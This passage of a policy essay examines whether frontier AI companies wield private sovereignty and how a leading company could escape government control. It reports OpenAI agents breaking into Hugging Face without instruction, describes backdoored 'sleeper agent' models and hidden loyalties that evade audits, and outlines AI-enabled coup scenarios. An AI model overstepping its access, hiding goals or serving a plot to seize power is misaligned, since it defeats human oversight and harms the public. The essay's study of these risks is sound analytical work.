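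Shelving the new model had little effect on other people. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra and could buy rival models, and OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. A scientist whose work the new model would have sped up did lose something, but so does anyone waiting for a product its maker has sent back for repairs. The shelving therefore doesn't count as private sovereignty under the tests of consent and exit. Nobody outside OpenAI could have the decision reviewed, but few people had a reason to want that.

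| Sign of private sovereignty | Anthropic drops its pledge | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| General rules | Partly met: the policy is general but addressed to Anthropic itself | Failed: one model |
| Final say | Partly met: a government could have required a pause | Met: no government was likely to order a release |
| Effects without consent | Met, if the dangers are real | Failed |
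| No practical exit | Partly met: customers can leave, bystanders cannot | Failed |
| No outside appeal | Met | Met |

Loosening a safety rule comes closer to governing than withholding a model does, although critics of private power usually object when an owner withholds something. Withholding a model looks like an ordinary business decision, largely because customers can buy another company's model instead. But switching to a competitor doesn't protect anyone from a risk that a developer takes in its own data centre.

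The shelving also left part of that risk in place. Jain said OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too, but the extremely high bar she claimed was for models shipped to users. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal training and tests, so a rule about public release would not have stopped them.

### The case that the decision belongs to others

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wrote *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* in June 2026, after Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable 5's help with AI development without telling users. He accepts that the leaders of the frontier companies mean well and that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but he objects that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

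He starts from the premise that the rest of the economy is coming to depend on AI, as it does on railways and electricity. He adds that researchers increasingly need permission from a few companies to work at the frontier, because universities can't pay the billions that a new model costs. He also believes that safety comes from correcting errors, as it did in medicine and aviation, and that this takes many people who are free to challenge one another. If he is right, a company that shuts researchers out is both governing a common resource and making it less safe.

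The decision was legally Anthropic's to make, because no law had given it to anyone else. Konwinski's premises support a different conclusion, that the decision should not be Anthropic's. Legislatures reached that conclusion about railways and telephone networks, which generally have to serve everyone on fair terms, but they had to pass laws to create that duty. His point about error correction is also a stronger argument against a ban on rival research than against a filter on attack code. Aviation became safer because investigators published what they learned from accidents, while permission to fly airliners remained restricted.

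By the five tests, the hidden limits resembled an act of government more than the shelving did. They applied a general rule to every customer, and those affected could not appeal a decision they didn't know about. Exit was easier, since other companies sold capable models, but a researcher who didn't know her answers were worse had no reason to leave.

Project Glasswing raises a harder problem, because Anthropic was choosing who could defend themselves first. Any principle for choosing involves political judgement. If the principle were to start with trustworthy defenders, an American company might think of the firms that run American infrastructure, while a citizen of a smaller country might think of her own government's cybersecurity agency. If it were to favour democracies, Anthropic would have to decide which governments count, what to do about an ally whose leaders were dismantling the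 courts, and whom to supply when two groups claimed to be a country's lawful government.

This is a convincing argument that the choice was political, and it supports having someone outside the company set the criteria and review how the company applies them. It does not show that Anthropic should have chosen nobody, because releasing the model to everyone or withholding it entirely would also have helped some people at the expense of others. Glasswing comes closer to private sovereignty than either decision in the table. It affected people who had never dealt with Anthropic but relied on software that the company had included or left out. Few models that spring could replace Mythos, and an organisation that Anthropic turned down could appeal only to Anthropic.

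Some critics compare the AI companies to the East India Company, a London trading company that came to rule much of India. It kept its own army, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773 but did not take over its territories until 1858. The comparison is a fair warning that a business can acquire the powers of a government step by step and that its home state may be slow to respond, but it overstates the power of today's model owners. They can deny people service or expose them to danger, but they have no police or tax collectors, whereas the East India Company could tax and imprison people who did not want to deal with it.

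Pope Leo XIV stated the critics' principle in general terms in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), where he rejected the assumption "that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". Fried notes in *Who Governs the Machine?* that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the encyclical's presentation in the Vatican. Olah argued that developers cannot set the ethical limits of their systems alone, because competition and money influence what they do.

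### Four defences, and how far each one goes

The owners can reply that any seller may refuse to sell. A baker doesn't have to explain why she won't supply a hotel, and it would be perverse to make OpenAI release a model that it expects to mislead its users. This argument fully justifies shelving a model, and it largely justifies refusing a customer who has other suppliers. But while it shows that an owner does no wrong merely by refusing, it doesn't show that the owner is accountable, since a right to refuse usually includes a right to give no reasons. It also doesn't answer Cohen, who started from the right to exclude and asked how much power it gives owners over people who need what they have. The only baker in a besieged town has the same legal right as a baker in London, but she has far more power because her customers can't buy bread elsewhere.

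Rost takes three conditions that accountability requires from the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. He judges that the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI meets all three, because the agency reviews them before sale, collects reports of harm and can withdraw its authorisation. OpenAI's interviews about GPT-6.1 Astra gave the public some information, but no comparable body could demand a fuller explanation or penalise a bad decision.

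Amodei's main defence is that somebody has to decide and the law is too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello in *The Lord of the Rings*. In September he wrote that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The record so far supports his premise. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, and *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown. A company with a finished model still has to decide whether to release it or hold it back.

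This shows that owners have to decide for now, but not that they must decide alone. Anthropic could have asked an independent panel to choose Glasswing's partners, and it has itself suggested that an independent body might one day take over such work. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, to slow AI development. No such assembly has legal force, but a company could promise to follow its decisions. The law also looks slow partly because the companies move so fast. The defence is also temporary, because Democrats take control of Congress in January and any law they manage to pass would settle the points it covers.

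A company's voluntary rule can be much weaker than the one it wants for everybody. In his proposals of 30 November, Amodei suggests that the law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable new model to improve future ones. InfoCom reports that his own company, Anthropic, plans to try a wait of 14 days. A short wait makes sense for a company whose competitors may not wait at all, which is a good argument for a law. Until one passes, the public has less protection than Amodei recommends.

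A private refusal can also check a government. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and if the state had owned the model, no outside supplier could have objected. Fried sets out the counterargument that democracies leave legal and political judgements, such as what counts as a weapon or as meaningful human control of one, to legislatures, courts and military authorities. If every supplier applied its own definitions, an operation might comply with one company's policy and break another's, and officers might discover this during a crisis.

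The Pentagon dispute shows that a private company can protect people from government power, but not that companies will do so reliably. A company that can refuse to assist mass surveillance can also refuse something lawful that most voters want, and in both cases it alone decides. The refusal was also a weak check, because OpenAI was willing to supply the Pentagon instead. A joint refusal by all the owners would have been a stronger check, but it would also have been better evidence that they were governing.

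The best evidence against calling the owners sovereign is that the state can overrule them, and can even close down a company's best products overnight. When the US government issued its export order in June, Anthropic argued that the problem was limited and comparable to issues in other companies' models, but it obeyed.

But the government's power over Anthropic gave Anthropic's customers no way to appeal. A Spanish hospital that lost access had no vote in the United States, and a researcher blocked by Anthropic's filters is not helped by the government's power to block her too. In Pettit's terms, someone who depends on two powers and controls neither is no freer than someone who depends on one. Anderson's term "private government" therefore fits the owners better than "sovereignty" does. Private governments, as she describes them, operate under the state's laws but still set terms for people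 who have no say and few alternatives. That description fits Glasswing and the hidden limits fairly well, but it hardly fits the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What Amodei and Altman say about their own power

Neither chief executive claims a right to govern. By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published proposals for regulation, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found remarkably similar.

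Altman told the podcaster David Senra in August that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He thought that fear of AI escaping human control could itself lead to such concentration of control, because frightened people might be willing to give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley takes the remark as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei. The warning is reasonable, but it also applies to OpenAI, which keeps its most powerful models closed and reserves Astra's full hacking abilities for a small group. Five weeks after the interview, the company decided on its own that GPT-6.1 Astra was not safe enough for the public.

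Amodei has gone further in asking for outside control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In his November essay, according to Stanton, Amodei warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. He wants a law that would allow dangerous models to be blocked.

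Amodei has been more hesitant about giving up control of his own company or its model. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, quotes two interviews. In February, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but that he would not do this today because legislation is so slow. In September, CBS asked whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He said that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, which would take years to arrange. "I don't know about handing over," he added.

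Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, doubts that any of this can work while the companies supervise themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he describes. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before the sale that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

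Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors have an effect only when government penalties back them up. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply in effect that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks and became binding later. That history is a reason to welcome evaluators as a start, but not to treat them as a means of outside appeal, since their job in Amodei's plan is to verify, report and help assess. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly say that at most frontier companies today, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything.

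Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz quotes this claim in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and comments that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Such sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, which few of these critics dispute.

Lovely objects that the public has a say only if the company grants it. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, but Lovely writes in Obsolete that companies alone decide whether such input counts and what to do with it. He adds that the companies ask people how they would adjust the technology, but never whether to build it. He compares Amodei to a hypothetical entrepreneur who was first to develop nuclear weapons and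 was merely open to the idea that governments should have a say in their use.

Lovely also claims that there seems to be no world in which Amodei would accept a fully subordinate position to governments. That is too strong, since Anthropic obeyed the June order and Amodei is asking Congress for powers that would bind his own company. But Lovely is right that the company decides what the public's input will change. In November Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Under that promise, Anthropic alone judges when to stop. Anthropic could change this without waiting for Congress. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a developer could sign a contract giving an outsider the power to stop it, which goes further than the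 evaluators Amodei and Altman have promised.

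## Whether a leading company could escape its government's control

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its newest models, and the company obeyed because it had no means of resisting. Some researchers think advanced AI could change this. In one scenario, a company gets so far ahead, perhaps within months, that its government can no longer control it. In a slower scenario, governments and companies stop needing people's work, and the public gradually loses control over both. Each scenario depends on AI that can do much more than today's models.

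### How a lead of months could become a lead of years

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, describes the fast route to escaping government control in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). She notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the past two years. She argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will become a much larger lead in capability.

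Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B when A's model becomes good enough to speed up A's research tenfold. Over the next three months, A makes as much progress as it would normally make in 30. B, still working at the old pace, only gets to where A was when the speed-up began. A's lead has grown from three months of ordinary progress to 30, about the time between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025.

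This result assumes that B does not speed up at the same time. B might do so if it could buy access to A's model or if its own model were nearly as good.

| B's research speed during the three months | B's progress, in ordinary months | A's lead at the end, in ordinary months |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 | 30 |
| Five times faster | 15 | 18 |
| Ten times faster | 30 | 3 |

If B speeds up as much as A, A's lead still equals three months of ordinary progress, but B can now make that progress in about nine days. It therefore matters a great deal whether A lets competitors use its best model for AI research. Limits like those Anthropic put on Fable 5 would slow B down, whatever the reason for them.

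Even if B gets no help, A's advantage is temporary. B reaches the same point three months later and then speeds up too, so when A's progress eventually slows, B catches up three months later. A therefore has to turn its lead into lasting power while progress is still fast. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* suggests that people who gained power through AI would probably use the same advantage to entrench themselves.

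Forethought's *AGI and World Government* lists three things that would make a leading project more powerful: faster progress, progress that continues for longer, and less reliance on outsiders. A tenfold speed-up is a demanding assumption, because AI would have to eliminate at least 90 per cent of the time research takes. If a fifth of research time goes on something AI cannot hurry, such as waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, research can go at most five times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. A three-month lead would then be worth at most 15 months of research at the earlier pace.

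In June, Anthropic judged that AI was still well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. But Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, predicts much faster progress within a year or two. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says this will happen as AI begins to automate AI research, as it has already automated mathematics. Mathematics may be easier to automate, because checking a proof takes little computing, whereas testing an idea for a better model can take a long and expensive training run.

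### When the police and the army depend on one supplier

Cotra expects institutions to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software companies already use it to find flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to detect fraud that is too fast and subtle for people to follow, and the police may need it to stop killings by drones.

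While several companies have models of similar strength, a government can use one company's model to defend itself against another's. If one company is years ahead, the other models may not be good enough for this. Cotra writes that people might then have to rely on Claude "to protect ourselves from Claude". The police and armed forces would depend on a single company, and if it had trained its model to obey its chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, the government would in effect be staffed by double agents. The company could also keep its best model off the market and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

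In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials could give up Claude, which had close rivals, but some still wanted Mythos, which had few. They would probably find it even harder to turn down a model that was years ahead.

The same dispute also suggests a safeguard. The Pentagon ran copies of Claude that Anthropic could not alter or shut down, and a government could require this for any model its forces relied on. This would protect the government from a company that changed its mind after the sale, but not from one that had trained the model to act against it.

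A company that kept its model to itself would have to turn designs into weapons, which takes materials, factories and people or robots to run them. It would also have to hide this work from the authorities. An attack on the military's computer networks seems the more plausible threat because it would need none of this equipment. But the company would have to launch it from data centres that the government can find and cut off from power.

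The company would also need a steady supply of chips. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia's products made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. A government that saw the danger could stop deliveries long before the company could make its own chips. But in the example above, officials might have only a few months to recognise what an unreleased model could do.

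### Seizing power with few accomplices

People who try to seize power usually need help from many others. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders, which has stopped some coups and deterred others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection. The three risk factors they describe apply to heads of state and military commanders as well as to company leaders.

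A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A human officer may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of punishment, but an AI system will reliably refuse only if its developers have designed it to. The main obstacle is that the leader would first have to automate much of the army or the civil service. That would probably take years and a lot of public money, so legislators and courts would have time to object. Such systems would help a head of government more than the head of a company, who has no army to automate.

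A developer could give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to behave normally until it had a chance to help a particular person take power. Company insiders have the advantage here because they control the training. If AI systems later train their own successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this simple hidden behaviour. A useful hidden loyalty would be much harder to create, since the model would have to recognise for itself the right moment to act and do nothing suspicious before then.

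Such a loyalty would also have to escape detection. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams, which could examine the weights and training data, succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions through an API, failed. One experiment cannot show how well audits would work against a developer determined to defeat them, but it suggests that a government should inspect how a company trained a model, because testing the model's answers may not be enough.

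The company's own staff are another obstacle, because many people work on a frontier model and any of them might notice unexplained training data and report it. This protection weakens as AI does more of the work. A company's internal checks can also fail, as the unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 showed.

A few people could keep exclusive access to a model that was better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy. This needs no new technology, since companies already use models before releasing them and reserve some abilities for approved users. The main protection is strong rival models, because other people can then use similar abilities to defend themselves. The group would also find it difficult to stay secret if it needed much computing power, because other teams in the company would notice that it was missing.

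A company leader would probably need more than exclusive access to a powerful model to escape his government's control, because that access does not give him soldiers. He might gain military force if the AI systems his company sells to the army were secretly loyal to him. The army would have to give those systems control of enough weapons, and its testers would have to miss the loyalty. Each of these conditions is conceivable, and a government can act to prevent each one.

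These plots also depend on the model doing what its owner wants. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July although nobody had told them to, so a plotter might lose control of his own AI. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* doubts that the first people to hold such influence would keep it. An AI system that had escaped control could take over the company, and so could a politician, because a few people are easier to corrupt or coerce than many. Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's essay, considers partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Nationalisation would keep the company under the government's control but could make the government's leaders much harder to control.

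### Losing power without a coup

Hadshar also thinks that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises, Hadshar points out that checks and balances developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed, and may not restrain someone with a vast and very fast AI workforce. Judge Lin, for example, took more than five months to rule on the merits of Anthropic's case. In that time, AI research running at ten times its present speed would make more than four years of ordinary progress.

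The slow route does not require such acceleration. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the people in charge have less reason to care what the public wants.

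A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI makes a sensible decision, and its competitors must do the same or lose business. When people lose influence in one area, they then lose it in others. For example, a company that earns more and employs fewer people can spend more on lobbying, while its former workers can no longer put pressure on it by striking. If the lobbying leads to laws that make automation more profitable, other companies automate faster. All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone.

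Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A government funded by income tax has a financial reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed, while one funded by oil can become rich without doing so. Many oil states have neglected or oppressed their people. AI could give every government a similar source of income.

Norway is a counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has used the money largely for the public's benefit, so countries that already have strong institutions may manage AI well too. But oil never replaced Norway's teachers, nurses or soldiers, so its government still needed its people in a way that a fully automated state would not.

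Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5, now heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. In *These Parchment Barriers*, written in a personal capacity, he makes a similar argument about force. Rulers have always had to bargain with the public because they needed people to fight for them and pay taxes. If machines can do the fighting and data centres can provide the revenue, rulers may no longer need to bargain. He adds that people could lose their power even if they still voted.

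AI could also strengthen the public. The economist Lionel Page suggests in *AI and democracy* (2026) that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their past statements. Few people now have the time or expertise to do this. Better information would make it harder for politicians to mislead voters, which matters as long as voters can remove them but would matter less to a government that no longer needed the public's support.

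Handing work over to AI does not by itself make a loss of power permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may still have the right to decide, as well as other ways of doing the work and institutions that can reverse the change. A country that lets AI process its tax returns can go back to human clerks if it still has people who understand the system and a legislature that can order the change. It would be in much more danger if it had neither.

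The slow route is at an early stage, if it has begun at all. In payroll records, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found weaker hiring of young people in some occupations but no general loss of jobs. Governments still depend on human workers for much of their revenue and nearly all their staff. Voters therefore have time to protect their position, but this may become harder once their work matters less.

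### What private ownership adds

On the slow route, private ownership affects who gains the power that workers lose, but it does not cause that loss, because a government that owned every AI model could also stop needing its people.

*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* argues that AI turns capital into a substitute for labour. Almost every adult can offer some labour, but a small minority owns most of the capital. Selling AI to everyone would not necessarily correct this imbalance, because a developer could make its systems widely available and still capture almost all of the economic benefit, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

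Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on the wages of 30 million workers. AI then replaces most of those workers, and the government instead gets 20 per cent of its revenue from each of three AI companies. It would lose a fifth of its revenue if one of the companies left, whereas one worker emigrating would have made almost no difference. Each chief executive could therefore ask for lower taxes or weaker safety rules in return for staying.

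The government would have some power over the companies too, because they could not easily move their existing data centres and would still need its courts to enforce their contracts. Both sides would have good reasons to reach an agreement, but neither would have to offer the former workers much. Under state ownership, the government could keep the revenue without bargaining with anyone.

Private ownership can protect people from a ruler, though it also exposes them to the owners' power. Anthropic's refusal to assist mass surveillance gave only weak protection, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. If one company were far ahead of its competitors, its refusal would be a much stronger check on the government, but the company would also be harder to control.

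If every citizen owned stock in the leading AI companies, more people would share the profits and depend less on their wages, but they would not necessarily control the companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, would keep their voting majority no matter how many other people invested.

### How likely experts think it is

In late 2025, a panel of 272 AI experts ranked "power centralization" fourth of 24 AI risks by expected severity over the next five years, behind dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the ranking in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give their ratings anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

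The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralization above 10 per cent, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk. Only five of the 24 risks stayed above that level. But Saeri and colleagues set a fairly low bar for a catastrophe, which could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (about a thousandth of the world's yearly output), or damage to society on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy. Power centralization also covers more than companies escaping their governments' control, so the estimate is weak evidence of how likely that is.

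*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies account for about 8 percentage points of this. Both figures assume that AI far more capable than people arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

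These figures are one person's judgements, and the author says the ranges are wide. They combine intuitive estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive estimates. They are also conditional on both assumptions coming true, so a reader who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of that would put the chance of reaching that outcome through company leaders alone at about 4 per cent.

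Most of the 23 per cent comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone contribute less because they have to get past their own government, which can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Heads of government already command the army and the police, so they don't face that obstacle.

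The June export order supports this reasoning, since Washington almost immediately stopped Anthropic from offering its best products. But officials knew about those products because Anthropic was selling them publicly. They would be less likely to stop a company that kept its strongest model secret. The 8 per cent also excludes the companies' part in an alliance between a democratic leader and an AI company, which may be the easiest way for a company to escape public control. The company could supply AI systems that obeyed the leader, who could supply the armed forces and legal authority the company lacked. The government's power to stop the company would then offer no protection, because the leader who held it would be the company's partner.

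## Ways to limit the gatekeepers, and what each costs

Taking power from a company that owns a model means giving it to someone else. A head of government who gained it might be harder to restrain than the company was, and if thousands of users gained it, some would be criminals. Spreading a dangerous ability weakens the gatekeepers but increases the number of people who could misuse it, and restricting it does the opposite.

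Suppose a public hospital in a country that is not a US ally wants to use a model with strong hacking abilities to find flaws in its patient records system before a ransomware gang does. Suppose also that each owner of such a model wrongly refuses 30 per cent of honest applicants and wrongly admits 2 per cent of attackers. If *k* owners decide independently and everyone applies to all of them, the probability that every owner refuses the hospital is 0.3^k, and the probability that at least one admits a given attacker is 1 − 0.98^k.

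| Owners | Chance that all refuse the hospital | Chance that at least one admits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 18% |

Going from one owner to three helps the hospital far more than the attacker, but going from three to ten helps the attacker far more. This assumes the owners make independent mistakes. If they all refuse the hospital because of its nationality, having ten owners helps the hospital no more than having one, while an attacker with good forged papers still gets ten attempts.

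*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that a system this powerful cannot be open, anonymous and safe for everyone at once. Identity checks give up anonymity to keep more of the openness and safety, but whoever runs the checks also becomes a gatekeeper. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez look for arrangements between secrecy and unrestricted release. They give the example of patents, which offered inventors temporary protection in exchange for telling the public how their inventions worked. This exchange is harder to arrange for a hacking model, because publishing a full account of how to build one would immediately help attackers.

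### A duty to deal fairly

Firms that own general-purpose AI could be required to offer similar customers similar terms, warn them before cutting them off, give reasons for a refusal and accept an independent ruling on appeal. The US Congress imposed much of this on railways in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which made them publish their rates, barred them from giving particular customers undue advantages and created a commission to hear complaints. Anthropic already publishes the criteria for its verification programme for security professionals, but a rejected applicant can appeal only to Anthropic.

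An appeals process could help honest applicants about as much as a second independent owner would, with less risk of admitting attackers. Suppose an appeals body reverses two-thirds of one owner's wrongful refusals and mistakenly reverses 1 per cent of its rightful ones. The hospital's chance of exclusion falls from 30 per cent to 10, and the attacker's chance of admission rises from 2 per cent to about 3. A second owner would cut the hospital's risk to 9 per cent but raise the attacker's chance to about 4. The advantage of appeals disappears if the appeals body wrongly admits 2 per cent of refused attackers instead of 1. A determined attacker could also use detailed reasons for a refusal to improve the next application.

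Schneier (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, suggests running AI like public water or electricity, with local or regional ownership and strict rules on what customers pay. But a water company doesn't need to ask what a household will use the water for, whereas the supplier of a hacking model does. The supplier can therefore offer equal terms only to applicants with equal credentials, and whoever defines those credentials takes over much of the owner's power. That body may not stay neutral. The railway commission, for example, also began licensing interstate lorry firms in 1935, and for decades it made it hard for new firms to enter the market.

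Cotra proposes a more radical duty, which would require a company to let anyone buy any model it uses internally. She wants to stop a company from building an unassailable lead with a model nobody else has. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that owners may also keep their best models in-house for ordinary commercial reasons.

Cotra's rule would still let a company withhold a model from everyone, provided the company also stopped using it. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, OpenAI would have had to stop using the model in its own work.

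However, if the owner of a model with strong hacking abilities had to sell it to anyone, the buyers could include ransomware gangs. If the rule allowed filters on the version for sale, Anthropic could comply by selling Fable 5 while its researchers used the less restricted Mythos 5. If the rule forbade filters, the owner would have to sell the unfiltered model to attackers or give it up. A workable rule might require the owner to sell to anyone who accepts the controls its own researchers work under, such as identity checks and logging. Rivals could then use the model for research on the same terms as the owner.

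Even this version would need a limit on prices, since a company could otherwise comply by charging more than anyone would pay. It would also need an exemption for testing, because a company can't discover a model's dangers without running it. If the model made research ten times faster, 60 days of unrestricted internal use would produce roughly 20 months of ordinary progress. The exemption would therefore have to cover tests but not research, and an inspector would need to see what the company was doing with the model.

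### More suppliers

Competition authorities can block mergers, forbid exclusive deals and sometimes make a dominant company share what its rivals need. The closest example is the US government's case over Google's search engine, filed in October 2020. In September 2025 a judge barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. That took almost five years, longer than ChatGPT has been out, and a model that led when a lawsuit began would be obsolete when it ended. Antitrust law is better suited to things that change slowly, such as the supply of chips, exclusive cloud contracts and acquisitions like Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face.

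An authority would also have trouble proving that the market as a whole lacks competition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024, and 453 active text models, up from 22. But these counts include models far below the frontier, which are of little use to a hospital that needs the best defence available.

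Competition also has drawbacks for safety. Cotra notes that it is difficult to keep several companies evenly matched, and that a tighter race leaves each of them less room to work on controlling its models. Competition law could obstruct a joint slowdown, since an agreement among rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel.

Anyone can use an open-weight model without permission, whether a hospital or a criminal gang. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that nobody has found a way to enforce safeguards on a model once its weights are widely available. They add that weaker open models avoid this danger but do not solve the problem of concentrated power. A lag of four to six months behind the frontier gives defenders with access to restricted frontier models time to repair their software, but leaves defenders without that access worse off than the best-equipped attackers.

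The supply of open models also depends on the companies that publish them. Stasenko argues that a community built on a "revocable gift" is not a commons, because the developers usually withhold the data and training code. The GPL, a free-software licence, made openness irreversible, but she sees no equivalent for weights. Her warning applies mainly to future versions, since downloaded copies keep working. Tunguz reports in *The Great Segmentation* that the Chinese developer Z.ai released a smaller model under a permissive licence in August and two days later put its flagship behind a review tied to the revenue of the companies that host it. If other developers do the same, open weights will become a weaker check on the owners.

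Konwinski proposes a research commons, a shared institution where scientists from many universities could work with frontier-scale computing and the best models without joining a company. Governments, philanthropists and willing companies would pay for it. Heath (2026), in *The fight to keep AI research in the open*, reports that Konwinski is spending $100 million of his own money on open research through the Laude Institute, which he co-founded. He also co-founded the AI search company Perplexity, so he has a business interest in wider access to models.

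Konwinski estimates that a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars, so his $100 million would pay for less than a tenth of one. He concedes that even a well-funded commons will not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity will lead its researchers to methods the companies overlook. Public money could do more, since Schneier puts the research budget that Congress oversees at $200 billion, and a $4 billion training run would take 2 per cent of that.

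Konwinski cites the internet, whose designers chose open protocols that anyone could build on. But Brookings adds that large technology companies benefited from that openness and then built closed services on top. Asawa and Gonzalez recall that the frontier developers also started with aims like those of the commons, but added profit-making companies because they needed money. Asawa and Gonzalez therefore want governments, industry and philanthropists to support the new institutions permanently.

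A commons is a sensible compromise for research because it would widen access without opening it to everyone. But a committee would have to decide who gets scarce computing time and who may study a dangerous model. If Congress paid for the commons, the committee might exclude the same foreigners the US government excluded in June. The hospital is not trying to do research, so it would gain only indirectly, from better defensive tools or better-informed regulators.

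### Public rules and outside audits

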